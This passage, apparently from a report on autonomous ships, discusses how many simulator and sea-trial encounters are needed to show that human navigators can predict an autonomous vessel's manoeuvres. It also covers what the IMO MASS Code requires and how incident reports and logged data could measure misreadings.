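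A ship that meets five others a day has about 1,800 encounters a year, so a 1% rate would mean 18 serious misreadings. Most would end without a collision because somebody would correct the mistake, but few shipowners would accept that many. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 test encounters without a serious misreading. A single misreading during the test would also raise the number of encounters needed to rule out a rate above 1%, to about 470.

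| Clean encounters | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the 40 collision-free encounters in the laboratory pool, if they were independent.

Independent results are hard to get, because an officer who misreads one slow turn will probably misread the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of encounters per person and ρ is how strongly one person's results resemble each other. If thirty officers each complete ten encounters and ρ is just 0.1, the 300 results give about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1.9%. By the tenth encounter an officer may also have worked out the software's habits, which an officer on a passing ship has no chance to do.

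Measuring how accurately people predict the ship's actions takes fewer encounters than measuring rare failures, but still more than most simulator studies collect. If observers get 285 of 300 predictions right, their true accuracy is probably between 92% and 97%. If 38 of 40 small-boat users are right, the proportion is also 95%, but the likely range is 83% to 99%, so the ship hasn't met the 85% criterion.

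Testing would be cheaper if computers screened out the common failures and people judged the doubtful cases. Automatic scoring can check thousands of encounters and reject software that turns late or to the wrong side. Human observers then see the manoeuvres that barely passed, along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to estimate how often people would misread the ship in ordinary traffic.

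### Approval and sea trials in 2026

IMO's MASS Code doesn't require a test of whether human navigators can anticipate the ship. Its objectives include letting all ships "safely coexist without impeding or negatively impacting each other", and the owner or builder must agree with the flag state on criteria for judging whether the ship is as safe as a conventional one. Before testing begins, the owner or builder submits a verification plan. The Code lists eight things for the plan to consider, including high-risk functions, unexpected inputs, faults, cybersecurity and fallback states, but none concerns what other crews understand.

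A flag state could still ask for the test. The plan has to consider the high-risk functions identified in the risk assessment, so if the assessment listed misreading by other ships as a hazard, inspectors would have a reason to require evidence from human observers. The Code also calls for additional surveys after major modifications to autonomous systems. That would be the time to repeat the test, since the Lighthouse simulations showed that new settings alone can change how a ship manoeuvres.

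Sea trials can provide evidence that simulators can't. Under the Code, a ship may start operating during its tests on a provisional certificate, which limits it to a stated period and area. IMO recommends model tests or simulations of the control system before the full-scale trial. The full-scale trial could include a crewed boat whose navigator doesn't know what the autonomous ship will do and radios predictions to a researcher. Some earlier trials used target boats that held a steady course, which gave no information about whether a navigator could predict the ship's actions.

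The crews of ordinary traffic in the trial area never agreed to take part. Researchers can reasonably record how these ships respond and ask their officers about it afterwards, but they shouldn't arrange close encounters with people who don't know they are in an experiment.

### What incident reports could add

Once the ship is in service, it soon has more encounters than any test included. The MASS Code calls for systems to keep data for at least 30 days, detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations and, where applicable, its automated decisions. Investigators can obtain this data on request, so they could compare what the software planned at each minute with what the officer on the other ship believed. This comparison is rarely possible after a collision between two crewed ships.

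But the log covers only A's side. If B's officer misreads A, feels alarmed and quietly turns away, A's software may record an uneventful pass, so someone has to ask the officer. A useful report form would record what the officer expected the ship to do, when they changed their mind and what changed it, as well as the time and position. Keeping data for thirty days may also not be enough if a confidential report takes weeks to reach the operator, so operators should keep the data from any encounter in which another ship manoeuvred unexpectedly.

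Reports alone don't give a rate of misreading, because nobody files one for an encounter that went well. AIS records can supply the number of encounters, at least with ships that carry AIS, but under-reporting is harder to correct for. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 encounters and receives no reports of misreading. If officers reported every case, the rate would probably be below 0.1%. If they report only one case in ten, the rate could be as high as 1%, which is no better than the limit from the 300 simulator encounters.
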